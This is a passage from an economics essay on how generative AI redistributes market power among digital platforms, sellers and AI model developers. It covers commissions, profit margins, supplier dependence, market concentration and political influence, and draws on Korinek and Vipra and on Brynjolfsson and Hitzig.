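In the third row, the developer takes the artist's share, so the platform gains almost nothing from replacing her. The platform can refuse any higher price because it could license a photograph instead. Once buyers no longer want photographs, the platform loses that alternative. A real platform would probably keep more than the last row suggests, because it brings customers the developer might not reach alone.

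*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines whether a model can become indispensable. A leading model is expensive to train but cheap to run, and the same model can write code, check contracts and plan holidays. These costs favour a few large companies. Korinek and Vipra compare the market to that of digital platforms in the early 2000s, when many firms entered and lost money for years until one or a few survivors could charge monopoly prices.

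They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. A marketplace becomes more useful as more people join, but a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other users. Competition also increased while they were writing. In September 2023 they described a market that OpenAI's GPT-4 dominated. By November 2024, sixteen developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92%. With open-weight models now so close behind, the second row of the table describes ordinary pictures better than the last two rows do.

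Platforms also make their suppliers compete with one another. Magnific has offered Alibaba's Wan 3.0 video model at half price and some other models without a usage limit. Four seconds of 4K video from Google's Veo 3.1 costs as many credits as about 28 images from Google's Nano Banana 2. By changing such prices, Magnific can steer customers towards a cheaper supplier, much as a marketplace can direct shoppers to a particular merchant. In October it launched its own image model, Magnific One, which plans composition, style and light before generating an image (Europa Press' *Magnific One añade la dirección de arte a la generación de imágenes* (2026)).

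Companies that build on other firms' AI still depend on their suppliers in other ways. When Google decided to retire an older Nano Banana model from October 2, 2026, Adobe said its apps would start removing it on September 10. Newer models can replace it, but Google set the timetable. Apple, which sets the rules for every iPhone developer, needed Google's help and its Gemini technology for the new Siri. Even a choice of several models can leave a company dependent on one supplier. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that competing models may run on the same company's cloud computers or chips.

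Model developers can also compete directly with their customers. The code editor Cursor built its business on models from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, which then sold their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. A model developer pays only the cost of running its model, while an independent tool pays the price the developer charges. Cursor therefore depended on its competitors, as a merchant does when Amazon sells the same products. SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, has since bought Cursor.

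Korinek and Vipra also worry about developers giving some companies early access to models. OpenAI, for example, let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could. One possible remedy is a rule like the one for American electricity companies, which must charge similar customers similar prices for similar service. Such a rule could stop a model developer from overcharging a stock library that competes with its chatbot, but the library could still lose customers to the chatbot.

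A customer can now use Magnific without leaving ChatGPT or Claude. She describes the picture in the chat, the assistant chooses a model, and Magnific sends back the result (Magnific). Magnific still holds her account and takes her payment, but she makes her request in a model developer's product, which could one day send it to another generator or make the picture itself.

### What the figures support

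The three accounts of where power goes lead to different expectations:

| | Platforms gain power | Power spreads | Model developers gain power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's share of a seller's revenue | Rises | Falls | May rise to cover AI costs |
| Income of the average seller | Falls | Could fall as more people sell | Falls where AI output replaces sellers |
| Platform's profit margin | Rises | Falls | Falls |
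| Number of active sellers | Falls where the platform replaces them | Rises | Could go either way |

Seller income is a poor way to tell the three accounts apart because it can fall under all of them. A novelist may earn less because Amazon takes a bigger cut or because thousands of new authors have entered the market. Commissions and profit margins distinguish the accounts better.

The clearest increase in commissions is on Amazon's printed T-shirts. Amazon halved the default royalty a week before it let customers design shirts with AI. That timing fits the first column, although Amazon may have had other reasons. Adobe, the most direct case of a marketplace selling generated output, still pays artists 33% on pictures, so its headline rate has not increased. Commissions can also understate what sellers pay. If a merchant has to buy sponsored prompts to appear in Amazon's shopping assistant,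 Amazon's share of her revenue rises while the commission stays the same.

Profit margins differ more. Amazon keeps much more of the price of a shirt when a customer designs it with AI than when it pays a designer. Magnific's revenue is growing fast but its profits are thin, which fits the third column. Shutterstock's library revenue has been falling steeply, as one would expect if buyers were leaving for outside tools.

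A platform can also have power over AI developers. Most of Apple's fees from generative AI apps come from ChatGPT. Apple can charge these fees because it controls the phone on which people subscribe, even though OpenAI may have the more advanced technology.

Growth in the number of sellers supports the view that AI lets newcomers in. On the stock library that Goldberg and Lam studied, the number of active artists grew relative to the branded markets, even as the number working without AI fell. New iPhone apps and e-books have also multiplied. But this growth doesn't show that sellers have more power. Authors who depend on Amazon for all their readers gain no say over its royalty when more authors join.

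Buyers' loyalty explains these differences better than the quality of anyone's AI. An iPhone owner can't easily switch to another app store, and Amazon's shoppers also want its delivery, but a designer who needs a picture can get one from a chatbot in seconds. This conclusion comes from a handful of companies, and none of them publishes the most useful figure, which is what its sellers earn after fees.

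### When the AI no longer needs sellers' work

Better AI would remove some of sellers' remaining protection. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that AI does worst in the "long tail" of rare situations with little data, and that unusual tastes are hard to predict. This favours sellers such as a photographer of an obscure craft or a shop whose customers have unusual tastes. They expect this advantage to shrink to ever rarer cases as AI learns from fewer examples. It may not shrink steadily, because people close to the customer can react faster when fashions or technology change quickly.

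Human-made training data would also matter less. Korinek and Vipra describe how developers can train a model in simulations, against itself, or on data that another model generated, which replaces some human work with computing. If these methods work well for pictures, artists can no longer protect their sales by threatening to withdraw their work from training data.

However, this would also weaken the platform, because a stock library's right to train on its artists' pictures is worth little if a developer can build an equally good generator without them. Adobe could still offer legal reassurance and a convenient place in Photoshop, but it would have lost one of the three scarce things it started with. Sales records may lose value as well. Korinek and Vipra cite research showing that a company with less data can catch up if each additional piece of data improves the model less than the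 one before.

A platform would then depend mainly on its customers' habits, which AI agents could weaken. If a person's assistant can make any picture she asks for, she has no reason to visit a picture marketplace, whether it offers photographs or generated images. Both the photographer and the marketplace would lose the sale. Physical goods are different because someone still has to store and deliver them, so Amazon's warehouses would remain valuable even if its search page did not.

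How much developers gain depends on how close their models stay in quality. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the company with the best AI uses it to build the next model faster than its rivals can. If that lead kept growing, one developer could charge platforms prices like those in the last two rows of the $10 table. If rivals and open-weight models kept pace, prices would stay near the cost of computing, and most of the gain would go to buyers or to platforms that could still attract buyers.

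### Concentration, inequality and political power

Market concentration is the share of a market that a few companies control. In the United States, the four largest retailers' share of retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. These changes came before generative AI, though earlier technology may have contributed to them. Measuring concentration by who sells the goods can also miss a platform's power. If Amazon raised its commission on every merchant, independent sellers would still account for 60% of the items sold.

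Income inequality can change independently of market concentration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list this among signs that AI may concentrate the economy, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be a sign of power spreading to individuals. A thousand such companies could make a market less concentrated and still leave most people who used to work in it with less income. AI-heavy novels are already a small example, with a few big earners and many titles that hardly sell.

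Growth at a platform doesn't necessarily benefit its employees either, as the job cuts at Magnific showed. Buyers may also gain. A charity that couldn't afford a photographer can now illustrate a leaflet, and that benefit doesn't appear in anyone's income.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe two ways economic power can become political. Large companies have more money and reason to lobby, and companies that control search or summaries influence what people read. A stock library has little of the second kind of influence, but Amazon's rankings affect which books people notice, Apple decides which apps may reach an iPhone, and Google and OpenAI answer questions about public affairs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the danger depends more on whether anyone can hold these companies to account than on centralisation itself.

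They also suggest a slower route. If AI makes skills less profitable, people may spend less time acquiring them, and more educated people tend to vote and participate in civic life more. The decline in artists' sales doesn't establish that link, but it makes a career in illustration harder to justify to a student who has to pay for training.

Korinek and Vipra argue that model developers pose the greatest political danger. If one or two developers controlled AI that could do any mental work, their market would be the whole economy and their power would extend far beyond it, making a platform's commission on photographs a minor concern by comparison.
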